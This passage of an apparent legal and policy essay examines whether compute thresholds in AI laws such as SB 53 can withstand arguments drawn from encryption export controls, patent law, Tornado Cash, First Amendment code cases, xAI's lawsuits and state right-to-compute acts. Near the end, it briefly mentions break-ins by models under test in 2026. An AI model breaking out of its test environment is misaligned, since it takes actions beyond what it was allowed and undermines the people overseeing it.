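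The government relaxed its encryption export rules in January 2000. Key length was no longer a major test, and companies could export ordinary retail products of any strength after a single technical review. People who posted open-source encryption online only had to inform the Commerce Department. Diffie and Landau attribute the change to several pressures, including online commerce, foreign competitors, a bill in Congress, and programmers around the world who could add encryption to open-source software themselves.

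This history partly supports critics of AI regulation, because the government tried to keep a useful general-purpose technology weak, failed to keep it from foreigners, and left its own citizens less secure. But the 40-bit limit required exporters to sell a weaker product or get permission, while developers can comply with California's SB 53 without weakening their models. The 2025 export rule on model weights, with its worldwide licence requirement, would have been a much closer parallel.

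The dispute also ended with a duty to notify, similar to what the AI laws now require. Diffie and Landau thought even that might be unconstitutional for open-source software. They also saw little point in it, since American intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. The objection that notice is pointless is weaker for frontier models, because a model's weights do not reveal how the developer tested it or protected it from theft.

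### Turnbull on the laws of mathematics

The argument came up again in Australia on 14 July 2017, when the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, spoke to reporters about making the rule of law apply online as well as offline (PM Transcripts, *Press Conference with the Attorney-General*, 2017). He wanted technology companies to help the police read encrypted messages. When a reporter raised the laws of mathematics, Turnbull called them "very commendable" but added that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia", according to The Independent.

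People mocked the remark for seeming to put law above mathematics, but in context Turnbull's point was more ordinary. He said he was no cryptographer and wanted to "secure [the companies'] assistance". *The Laws of Mathematics and the Laws of Nations* (Lin, 2017) quotes the attorney-general, George Brandis, as seeking "essentially the same obligations" for internet companies and device makers as existing law already imposed. Turnbull was also right that Parliament can forbid a company to sell a product, whatever mathematics the product uses.

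The obstacle appears when a law requires messages to be readable by the police and secure against everyone else. In end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the recipient's devices have the key. Without it, even police with a court order have no known way to break a well-designed cipher that is much faster than trying one key after another. With a 128-bit key, this takes about 1.7 × 10^38 attempts on average. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than five trillion years.

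A company that receives such an order can comply only by changing the system, for example by keeping a copy of every key or secretly sending each message to a second recipient. A thief or a foreign spy could then use the same access, because a key works for anyone who has it, with or without a warrant. Human Rights Watch's *Encryption and Human Rights* (2017), a letter to Turnbull, urged him not to ban end-to-end encryption or make companies weaken their products. A ban would not have stopped criminals from using encryption methods published in textbooks. The law Australia passed in December 2018 lets agencies order companies to help, but does not let them demand a "systemic weakness".

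Reporting a training run does not raise Turnbull's problem, because a developer can count the operations, describe its tests and publish the result without changing the model. The closest parallel to that problem is probably SB 1047's duty to guard published weights against unsafe modifications, which developers could not reliably meet. But that was an engineering difficulty, and better methods might remove it.

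### Patents on formulas

The best case for saying that mathematics has a special legal status comes from American patent law. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and the Supreme Court has long held that abstract ideas, including formulas, cannot be patented.

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), two inventors sought a patent on a method for converting numbers between two binary formats. One format encodes each decimal digit separately, so 53 becomes 0101 0011, and the other encodes the whole number, so 53 becomes 110101. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the method had no substantial use except on a computer, so a patent would in practice have covered the mathematics itself.

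In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the applicant had a formula for updating the temperature or other limit that triggers an alarm during a chemical process. The formula was the only new part, and the Court refused the patent even though others could still have used the formula for other purposes. Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr*, the Court held that a rubber-curing process using a known equation was eligible for a patent, because the inventors claimed an industrial process and not the equation itself.

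In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court set out a two-step test for such cases. A court asks whether a patent claim is directed at an abstract idea and, if so, whether the claim adds something inventive. Alice had claimed a computerised way to reduce the risk that one party to a trade fails to pay. The Supreme Court held that using a trusted intermediary was an old idea and that an ordinary computer added nothing inventive.

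The line is hard to draw for AI. Google DeepMind applied for a patent on a way to train a model on new tasks so that it keeps its skill at earlier ones. A panel of the US Patent Office's appeal board rejected the claims as an abstract idea, treating the method as mathematics. In September 2025 a review panel led by the office's director overturned the rejection because it found that the method improved how the model worked. If specialists in one office can disagree about whether a training method is mathematics, the label is a poor basis for deciding which laws may apply to it.

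These cases support the view that the law should keep formulas free for everyone to use, and the AI laws do so. They do not support an exemption from regulation, because refusing a patent only denies one person a monopoly. Governments closely regulate uranium, for example, even though nobody can patent a mineral found in the ground.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency comes from. It is a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, the shared public record of a cryptocurrency's transactions. A user deposits a fixed amount into a common pool and later withdraws it to a new address by proving mathematically that one of the deposits was theirs, without revealing which. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change or stop the main contracts.

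In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use the service. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. The following month, the Treasury clarified that although Americans could not use the program, they could still copy, publish, discuss and teach its code.

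Six users sued and won on appeal. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the relevant law, passed in 1977, lets the government block foreign "property". It found that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The judges acknowledged the danger of money laundering but left it to Congress to update the law.

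The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a federal judge in Texas ruled the next month that they had been unlawful. However, in August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the program's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

The court was interpreting the word "property" in one statute. It did not hold that software is beyond regulation or that the Constitution protects it, although the ruling is sometimes taken to mean that governments cannot regulate code. An AI threshold avoids the problem the Treasury had, because the duties fall on the company that trained the model, which can be located and fined. The decision would matter more for a law meant to control copies of published weights.

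### Comparison with AI thresholds

The table compares these disputes with SB 53, which is typical of the American laws now in force.

| Rule | What officials counted | What the rule forbade or required | How the number aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | Theoretical operations per second | A licence, or advance notice, for some foreign sales | Rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years |
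| Encryption exports | Bits in the key | A licence for stronger products | From 40 bits in 1992 to 56 in 1998; no longer decisive from 2000 |
| Patent law | Nothing | No private monopoly on a formula | No number to age |
| Tornado Cash sanctions | Nothing | No use by Americans | No number to age |
| SB 53 | Total operations in training | Reports and, for large developers, a safety framework | Same figure since the 2023 executive order |

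Both export limits became too strict as technology improved. They covered more and more ordinary products, whose makers had money at stake and pressed the government to relax the limits. An AI threshold can also become too strict as computing gets cheaper, but it can become too lenient as training methods improve.

Companies that a threshold newly covers will complain, as Apple did, while companies that stay below it have little reason to object. Without outside evidence about danger, officials who update an AI threshold are therefore likely to hear mostly from people who want it higher, although Anthropic asked for a lower one.

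A duty to review the threshold may not prevent this. In 1997 Congress required the president to assess the military uses of faster computers whenever the export limit changed. Successive presidents raised the limit but submitted reports that the Government Accountability Office was still calling incomplete in 2006. The Defense Department replied that a full assessment was impractical because the technology changed too quickly and had too many military uses.

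## Is training or publishing a model protected speech?

In the United States, critics who treat computing and sharing code as protected freedoms can appeal to the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. They argue that if code is speech, so is an AI model, and a law that burdens it needs an unusually good justification. American courts have accepted that code can be speech, but they have also let governments restrict programs because of what the programs do when run. No appeals court has yet decided whether training a model is expression.

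### How courts test a speech claim

A judge first asks whether the activity is expression. Books, films, music and video games count as expression, and so does conduct that conveys a message, such as burning a flag at a protest. Most activities do not, even when speakers depend on them. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close an adult bookshop where prostitution took place, because the law they used dealt with prostitution and had nothing to do with books.

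If the activity is expression, how strictly a judge reviews the law depends on why the law applies to it. A ban on leaflets about abortion applies because of what the leaflets say, so it is "content-based" and faces strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it usually fails to do. A volume limit on concerts in a park applies regardless of what the band sings, so it faces only intermediate scrutiny. A law can pass that test if it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

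The Supreme Court set out a version of the intermediate test in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), when it upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government wanted the cards intact so that the draft would run smoothly, a reason unrelated to his message.

A law that doesn't restrict expression generally needs only a rational basis, meaning a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. Almost all economic regulation passes this test, so the outcome of a case often depends on which test the court applies.

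### The code cases

The main cases about code arose from the export controls on encryption and from a later dispute over copying DVDs.

In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook on cryptography but not a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book. Karn sued. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but upheld the restriction. The judge reasoned that the government controlled the disk because it could help a computer encrypt messages, not because of any idea it conveyed. Responsibility for the controls then moved to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question.

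Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, did better for a time. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining the method. Officials at first claimed control over both, but dropped their claim over the paper after he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech, finding no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French.

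In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing, and that the system gave officials too much discretion. The majority stressed that its ruling covered source code, not all software.

The Ninth Circuit's 1999 opinion in *Bernstein* is not a precedent, although people often cite the case as having established that code is speech. The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the controls in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Patel's rulings do not bind other courts.

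*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that code is mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. But the court did not strike down the export rules. It said they should face intermediate scrutiny because of what the code can do, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

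*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the fullest treatment of whether code is speech. Film studios sued Eric Corley under a 1998 copyright law after his hacker magazine, *2600*, posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that computer programs can be speech. It added that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English.

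The court still upheld an order that stopped Corley from posting the program or linking to it, because the law regulated the program's ability to unlock a DVD, regardless of what it might teach a programmer. A recipe has no effect until a cook reads it and decides to follow it, but a computer runs a program without anyone needing to understand it.

A year earlier, in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the same court had considered software that signalled when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers advised customers to follow the signals without using their own judgement. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the software when customers used it that way.

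These rulings support a limited version of "code is speech". They give programmers a strong claim to publish code so that others can learn from it, but none of them prevents a government from regulating a program for what it does.

### From a research paper to a training run

A paper that describes a training algorithm has the strongest protection. A law against publishing it would restrict the paper because of what it teaches, so courts would apply strict scrutiny. The government briefly won such a restriction in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

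Training code resembles the programs in *Junger*. Researchers read it, correct it and learn from it, so courts that follow that case would treat publishing it as expression. A restriction based on what the code does would probably face intermediate scrutiny. California's SB 53 does not restrict research papers or training code.

Whether weights are expression is much less certain. A person reading one weight a second would need about 2,200 years to read all 70 billion in Llama 3 70B, and would understand almost nothing from them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute models, largely because people neither write nor read the weights. Weights differ in this way from Bernstein's program, which he had written and his colleagues could discuss.

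The fact that people can't read a model's weights does not settle whether the weights are protected speech. A digital film is also stored as numbers nobody reads, and the law protects it because a player turns those numbers into pictures and sound. Supporters of protection can say that weights similarly become text when somebody runs the model. But a developer does not choose each answer the way a film-maker chooses every scene. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that a chatbot's answers are not its developer's speech, because the developer neither knows nor intends what the chatbot will say in a particular conversation.

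Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that even if a chatbot has no rights and its developer isn't speaking, its users have a right to receive information and to use the chatbot to compose their own speech. The Supreme Court protected listeners in this way in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a restriction on receiving communist propaganda by post, even though the foreign governments that produced the propaganda had no First Amendment rights.

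Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?* (2014) argues that the First Amendment should protect people from laws that deliberately interfere with their efforts to learn. This argument would help a researcher who downloads weights to study how a model works, but would be less help to a company that bought the same weights to run its call centre.

Robert Post argued in *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment* (2000) that encryption code deserved protection because it was part of a discussion among computer scientists, but that laws about using the same code to encrypt messages raised no similar First Amendment issue. On that view, weights that researchers share and analyse have a fair claim to protection, but a transfer of weights is not necessarily speech.

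Even if courts accept that weights are expression, *Corley* would let the government regulate what the weights do. This reasoning fits a model that breaks into computers by itself, since the danger doesn't depend on anyone reading its words. It fits less well when a model explains how to make a pathogen, because the harm comes from information that a person reads and acts on. A law aimed at such answers looks more content-based, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government would then rely on its very strong interest in preventing mass deaths.

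The unenforced 2025 export rule on model weights would have been a good test of the free-speech argument, because it relied on licences, like the system the Ninth Circuit panel objected to in *Bernstein*. But the rule exempted published weights, so people who publish weights, who have the best claim to be speaking, had no reason to challenge it.

Running a large training job is the hardest of these activities to call speech. Tens of thousands of chips multiply numbers for months, and nobody receives a message from them. A limit on training would usually need only a rational basis, unless the company could show that the limit indirectly restricted expression. Some states have passed statutes that protect computing itself, which would be less necessary if the First Amendment clearly protected it.

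Critics have one precedent that fits compute thresholds well. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed the tax, and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) because it singled out the press and fell on only a few large papers.

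A developer could argue that computing is the paper and ink of AI, and that SB 53 singles out a few companies whose products mostly generate words and images. It could cite the weather-forecasting model, which SB 53 does not cover, as support. The comparison is weaker if general-purpose models differ from other software in the dangers they may pose rather than the opinions they may express. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, the Supreme Court upheld special duties for cable television companies under intermediate scrutiny, because the duties responded to a technical feature of cable networks rather than to the channels' content. SB 53 also differs from the Minnesota tax on newspapers because it requires reports rather than payments.

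### xAI's suit over training data

The leading First Amendment case on AI, xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, concerns what a developer must publish. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the summary must address at least twelve topics, including the data's sources, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law has no compute threshold. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* notes that the law does not make companies reveal source code or weights.

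Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary of its data the next day. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to suspend the law during the case. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, taking its trade secrets without compensation, and using terms too vague to follow. It also argued that the law's exemptions for aircraft, network security and national defence showed that the state was favouring some ideas over others.

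When the government compels speech, courts usually start with strict scrutiny, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The *Zauderer* test is even easier for the government to meet, allowing a law to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

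Courts disagree about how far the easiest test extends. Some have applied it to health warnings and country-of-origin labels, while a few judges would confine it to preventing deceptive advertising. The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to meet. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about carrying mobile phones close to the body, but courts have since struck down cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

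On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He found that the law probably concerned commercial speech, because it gave people information for comparing AI products. xAI had claimed that California really aimed to eliminate bias in training data, but the language it relied on came from a supporter of the bill, not the statute. He also found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information.

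According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, Bernal was inclined to see the required information as factual and uncontroversial. He still chose the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to say whether the law required more than necessary. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech but had not shown that it was likely to win. Its trade secret claim was too general because it had not explained what was unusual about its own data.

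xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit that month. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its opening brief, which says that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to compel speech. California replied in July that the information is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from an AI policy group that supports the law, gives 22 July as the deadline for outside briefs and expected a decision later in 2026.

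Outside groups have mostly compared AB 2013 to a food label. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and 28 scholars and organisations call the summaries factual product information, like a list of ingredients. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also describes a brief supporting transparency. The Knight Institute exists to defend free speech, so its support for California suggests that people can care about the First Amendment without opposing disclosure laws.

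The food label comparison is persuasive for basic facts, such as whether a company licensed its data. It is less persuasive if the state demands enough detail for a rival to copy the company's methods. But Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal much.

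### xAI's suit against Colorado

In April 2026 xAI made a broader claim in a suit against Colorado over SB 24-205, a state law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company wrote that "every choice" it makes when developing its model, Grok, is "an expressive act protected by the First Amendment".

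The complaint illustrates this with basketball. A model might link Denver's Nikola Jokić to basketball with a weight of 0.6 and Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander with 0.3, and so name Jokić as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City could choose training data that raised the second weight to 0.9, and the model would name Gilgeous-Alexander instead. The example is simplified, as xAI acknowledges, because a real model spreads such associations over a great many weights. But developers do make choices of this kind when they decide which answers to reward and write standing instructions for how a model should treat political questions.

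xAI relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they decide which posts to show. The comparison helps xAI where it deliberately gives Grok a point of view. It is less clear for behaviour that nobody chose. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still making an expressive choice if it leaves the decision about which posts are hateful to an AI system.

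A Florida judge considered the related question of whether a chatbot's output is speech in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 she said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that it was. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, so the appeals courts never considered the question.

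The Colorado suit has not settled the question either. The Justice Department moved to join xAI's side on 24 April. According to StateScoop (2026), the parties then asked the court to pause the case while the legislature reconsidered the law, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it or any replacement until he had finished writing the rules. A magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April, but that order followed from the agreement to wait, so it does not show that a court accepted xAI's theory. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) explains that Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one on 14 May.

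xAI has also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. A federal court refused in July, and again on 4 September, to suspend that law, according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

Much of xAI's case against Colorado would not work against a compute threshold. The company complained that SB 24-205 singled out some subjects, such as employment and housing, but not others, such as computer coding and protein folding. It also complained that it would have to retrain Grok to give different answers. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies regardless of the subject or what the model says about it, and SB 53 doesn't tell developers what their models should say.

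### What the rulings could mean for SB 53, New York and Illinois

A company that wins a compelled-speech case gains a right to stay silent. If xAI defeated AB 2013 completely, it could stop publishing summaries of its training data, but the ruling would not affect how many operations it may use to train a model. The same would be true of a successful challenge to SB 53's reporting requirements. To claim a constitutional right to carry out a training run, a developer would need a different argument, that training is itself expression.

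The Ninth Circuit's decision will also have a limited immediate effect. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, so even a victory for xAI would leave SB 53 in force until somebody challenged it. But the court's reasoning would bind federal trial judges in California. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers supporting California think xAI will probably lose, but worry that a broad ruling in its favour could threaten nearly any disclosure law.

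A victory for California might not protect SB 53 either. Bernal upheld AB 2013 for the time being because its summaries help people choose between products. SB 53's safety frameworks are meant mainly to help the public and the state judge the risk of a catastrophe, which is less relevant to choosing a product. If the Ninth Circuit treats information as commercial speech only when it helps customers, SB 53's publishing duties could face strict scrutiny.

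In 2024 the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation, because the law drew them into contested political questions. It also blocked a law that required online businesses to assess whether their products exposed children to harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly makes it give an opinion on catastrophic risk, a subject on which LeCun and Bengio flatly disagree.

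California could reasonably reply that its definition of catastrophe refers to deaths, injuries and property damage, not to offensive or misleading ideas. The state also lets each developer describe its own methods and conclusions, so a company that considers the risk negligible can say so. Makers of products containing glyphosate, by contrast, complained that they would have to print a warning they believed to be false. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, which weakens any claim that the state is taking their property.

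xAI's own arguments could make a later suit against SB 53 awkward. In its motion against AB 2013, it complained that the law does not make developers warn the public about dangers, and said that reports on how well models perform are far more useful to consumers than lists of data. SB 53 asks for information about dangers and how developers test for them. The motion also cites a frontier AI framework that xAI published on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

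New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts there could consider its decision but would not have to follow it. The laws also impose duties other than publishing, which a court would assess separately. The table compares a possible ruling that applies strict scrutiny to duties to publish with a much bolder one that treats training itself as expression.

| Duty | State | If duties to publish face strict scrutiny | If training counts as expression |
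|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and model reports | All three | In serious danger | Still mainly a question of compelled speech |
| Report incidents to the state | All three | Safer, but still open to challenge | Still mainly a question of compelled speech |
| Do not punish staff who report serious dangers | California | Unaffected | Probably unaffected, since newspapers obey employment law too |
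| Undergo a yearly outside audit | Illinois | The audit is probably safe, but publishing the auditor's report is not | More open to challenge |
| File a statement before developing a frontier model | New York and Illinois | Similar to reporting incidents | The likeliest target, as a condition on speaking |

Requirements to report to the state are less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than requirements to address the public directly, because Bernal distinguished the two, following a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on drug prices. They are still open to challenge, since the social media law that the Ninth Circuit blocked also required reports to the state.

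If training were speech, the filing requirement would raise the most serious question because it would resemble the licensing system in *Bernstein*. But the panel in that case objected to officials' freedom to refuse permission, and neither New York nor Illinois gives its filing office that freedom.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgements, and to avoid making them adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Similar reasoning favours using a count of operations to decide when a law applies. The count doesn't depend on the subject of anyone's speech because it ignores what a model is for, which critics consider a flaw. A threshold based on how well a model answers questions about pathogens would be easier to attack as content-based. The lower threshold in President Biden's executive order for models trained mainly on biological sequences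 would also be easier to attack on that ground, although the order's duties were light and its security reasons strong.

The Bonta–Becker bill would be a better test of whether the First Amendment protects a right to compute, because it would limit the share of computing that a laboratory may use to build better AI. To defeat that cap, a company would have to persuade a court that using chips to improve a model is expression, or that limiting this work suppresses the speech the improved model would make possible. It could not win by arguing that the state was forcing it to speak. California would answer that it wanted to slow a dangerous industrial process, regardless of the resulting model's output. That would be a strong defence under *O'Brien* and *Corley*.

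## Laws that create a right to compute

Some state legislators have tried to create a right to compute by statute instead of waiting for judges to find one in the First Amendment. Montana was the first state to pass such a law, the Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025. It lets state and local governments restrict computing only for very strong reasons.

The act's sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had passed a 2023 law protecting Bitcoin miners from hostile local rules, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The new act passed the state Senate 50–0 and the House 61–38, where three Democrats joined all 58 Republicans (Olness and Dietrich, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025).

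### Montana's act, clause by clause

The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) states that governments increasingly propose "far-reaching restrictions" on private computing. It also acknowledges that technology industry leaders have warned of high risks from some uses of powerful computers.

The findings then tie computing to two rights in the state constitution, the right to acquire, possess and protect property and the right to free expression. The legislature says these together "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. Including property helps a company that trains models, because the chips are clearly property, while the company may struggle to show that a training run is speech.

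The act protects "computational resources", which it defines as any tool, technology, system or infrastructure, digital or analog, that facilitates computing or the storage, transmission or use of data. Read literally, this includes analog tools as simple as a slide rule. More importantly, it includes a data centre, the chips inside it and the software that trains a model.

Any government action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of these resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The government needs evidence that the rule is necessary, and the rule may not reach much further than the problem. The interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. This test is close to the strict scrutiny that courts apply to content-based limits on speech.

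The act lists four interests that qualify as compelling: making sure AI-controlled infrastructure has a risk policy, stopping fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The list is open-ended. It does not include catastrophic risk from AI, but a court would almost certainly accept preventing mass deaths as a compelling interest.

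The main clause describes restrictions on computing as something "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the act applies only to restrictions that do. Under the second reading, a challenger would have to prove the infringement first, and the act would add much less to existing constitutional protections.

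If an AI system that makes consequential decisions controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or a water system, the act also requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy. The operator can write the policy after the system is in use, and the act sets no deadline or penalty. It does not define a consequential decision, and one of the standards it cites, "ISO/IEC 4200", is apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001.

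Zolnikov's original bill was stricter. According to MultiState, it would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, but the legislature removed that requirement. Even a bill written to resist AI regulation originally included a shutdown duty, as SB 1047 did. Zolnikov's applied to a dangerous use, whereas SB 1047's applied to the training of a large model, and Ng wants the law to make that distinction.

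### The model bill and its successors

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts model bills for state legislators, adopted its own *Right to Compute Act* on 11 August 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). ALEC's bill repeats the findings, test and definitions in Montana's act almost word for word but leaves out the duty to write a risk policy. In places it still refers to "sections 1 through 7", the numbering of Montana's act.

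New Hampshire considered both a constitutional amendment and a statute. The amendment, CACR6, would have provided that "the right of individuals to use computation resources shall not be infringed". It made no exception for a compelling interest. It mentioned only individuals, so it might not have protected the companies that train frontier models. A House committee voted 17–0 against it, and the House rejected it on 7 January 2026, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025).

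New Hampshire's HB 1124, as reproduced in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), uses Montana's test and adds privacy to the rights that computing supposedly embodies. It avoids Montana's awkward phrase by plainly forbidding restrictions on computing that fail the test. The House passed the bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as a bill that did not become law. According to Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), 96 of the 108 public submissions opposed it.

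Ohio legislators introduced HB 392 in July 2025, and a House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* showed no vote by the full House as of August.

The Ohio General Assembly's amended *Ohio Right to Compute Act* protects the "development" of computational resources, which should cover training a model. But it binds only local governments and state agencies, and its definition of a state agency excludes the legislature. Ohio's legislators could therefore pass this bill and enact a copy of SB 53 the next year. Courts would probably reject a company's argument that the bill stops agencies from enforcing any restrictive law, including one the legislature passed, because they usually give priority to a later and more specific statute.

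As of summer 2026, Montana was still the only state with a general right to compute. Arizona enacted a narrower law in April 2025 that stops local governments from restricting people's computing at home. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was still in a House committee in March 2026, and LegiScan's *VA HB1521* (2026) lists a related Virginia bill as dead.

### Three imagined rules under Montana's test

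Montana has no compute threshold, so nobody has had reason to challenge one there. Suppose a Montana agency adopted three rules: developers must report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, they need a licence before such training, and no training run may exceed 10^27 operations.

The act applies only to a government action that "restricts the common or intended use" of computing by the owner or the owner's "invitees", which presumably include customers who rent chips. It also protects computing only for lawful purposes. The agency might argue that training without a licence is unlawful and so unprotected, but then the act would never protect against a ban, since every ban makes the banned activity unlawful. It would be more sensible for a court to ask whether the training would be lawful without the challenged rule.

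The reporting duty is probably not a restriction on use. A company that must describe its safety tests after releasing a model can still run the same training on the same chips, and any fine is for failing to report. The company's best reply is that the act defines a government action to include a "condition". This reply would be stronger if the company had to file before it started, as it must in New York and Illinois from January 2027.

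If a court treated reporting as a restriction, the state would have to show that the information helps prevent a very serious danger and that it could not get the information less intrusively. The state would have a good case on the second point, because reporting is about the mildest thing a government can require. The threshold would be harder to defend, because McCandlish's disclosure suggests that it misses many capable models, and a rule that misses much of a problem can look badly tailored. Such a rule can still survive strict scrutiny. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the US Supreme Court upheld one that left part of the problem alone, because a state may begin with its most pressing concerns.

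**The licence** is a restriction because the act's definition includes a "permit". The state would need evidence that training endangers the public before release, and that reports, audits or security standards would not be enough. The break-ins by models under test in 2026 support the first point, but they support the second much less because the obvious remedy is a properly isolated test environment. On that evidence, a licence for every run above 10^26 operations would probably fail. A licence would have a better chance if it applied only to developers whose earlier models had, in tests, given real help with weapons of mass destruction.

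**The cap** restricts use most directly. The state would have to show that no other safety measure could make training above 10^27 operations acceptable, and explain why the cap also blocks a weather-forecasting model trained with that much computation. A limit like the one in the Bonta–Becker bill, which targets AI that improves AI, fits its purpose more closely. But the main evidence that such a limit is necessary would have to come from systems that nobody has built yet, and the word "demonstrably" makes it hard to justify a limit as a precaution.

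The act therefore requires the state to justify a rule only if the rule counts as a restriction. Any rule that does must pass the same test, whether it requires a one-page filing or imposes a ban.

### Whom the act can bind

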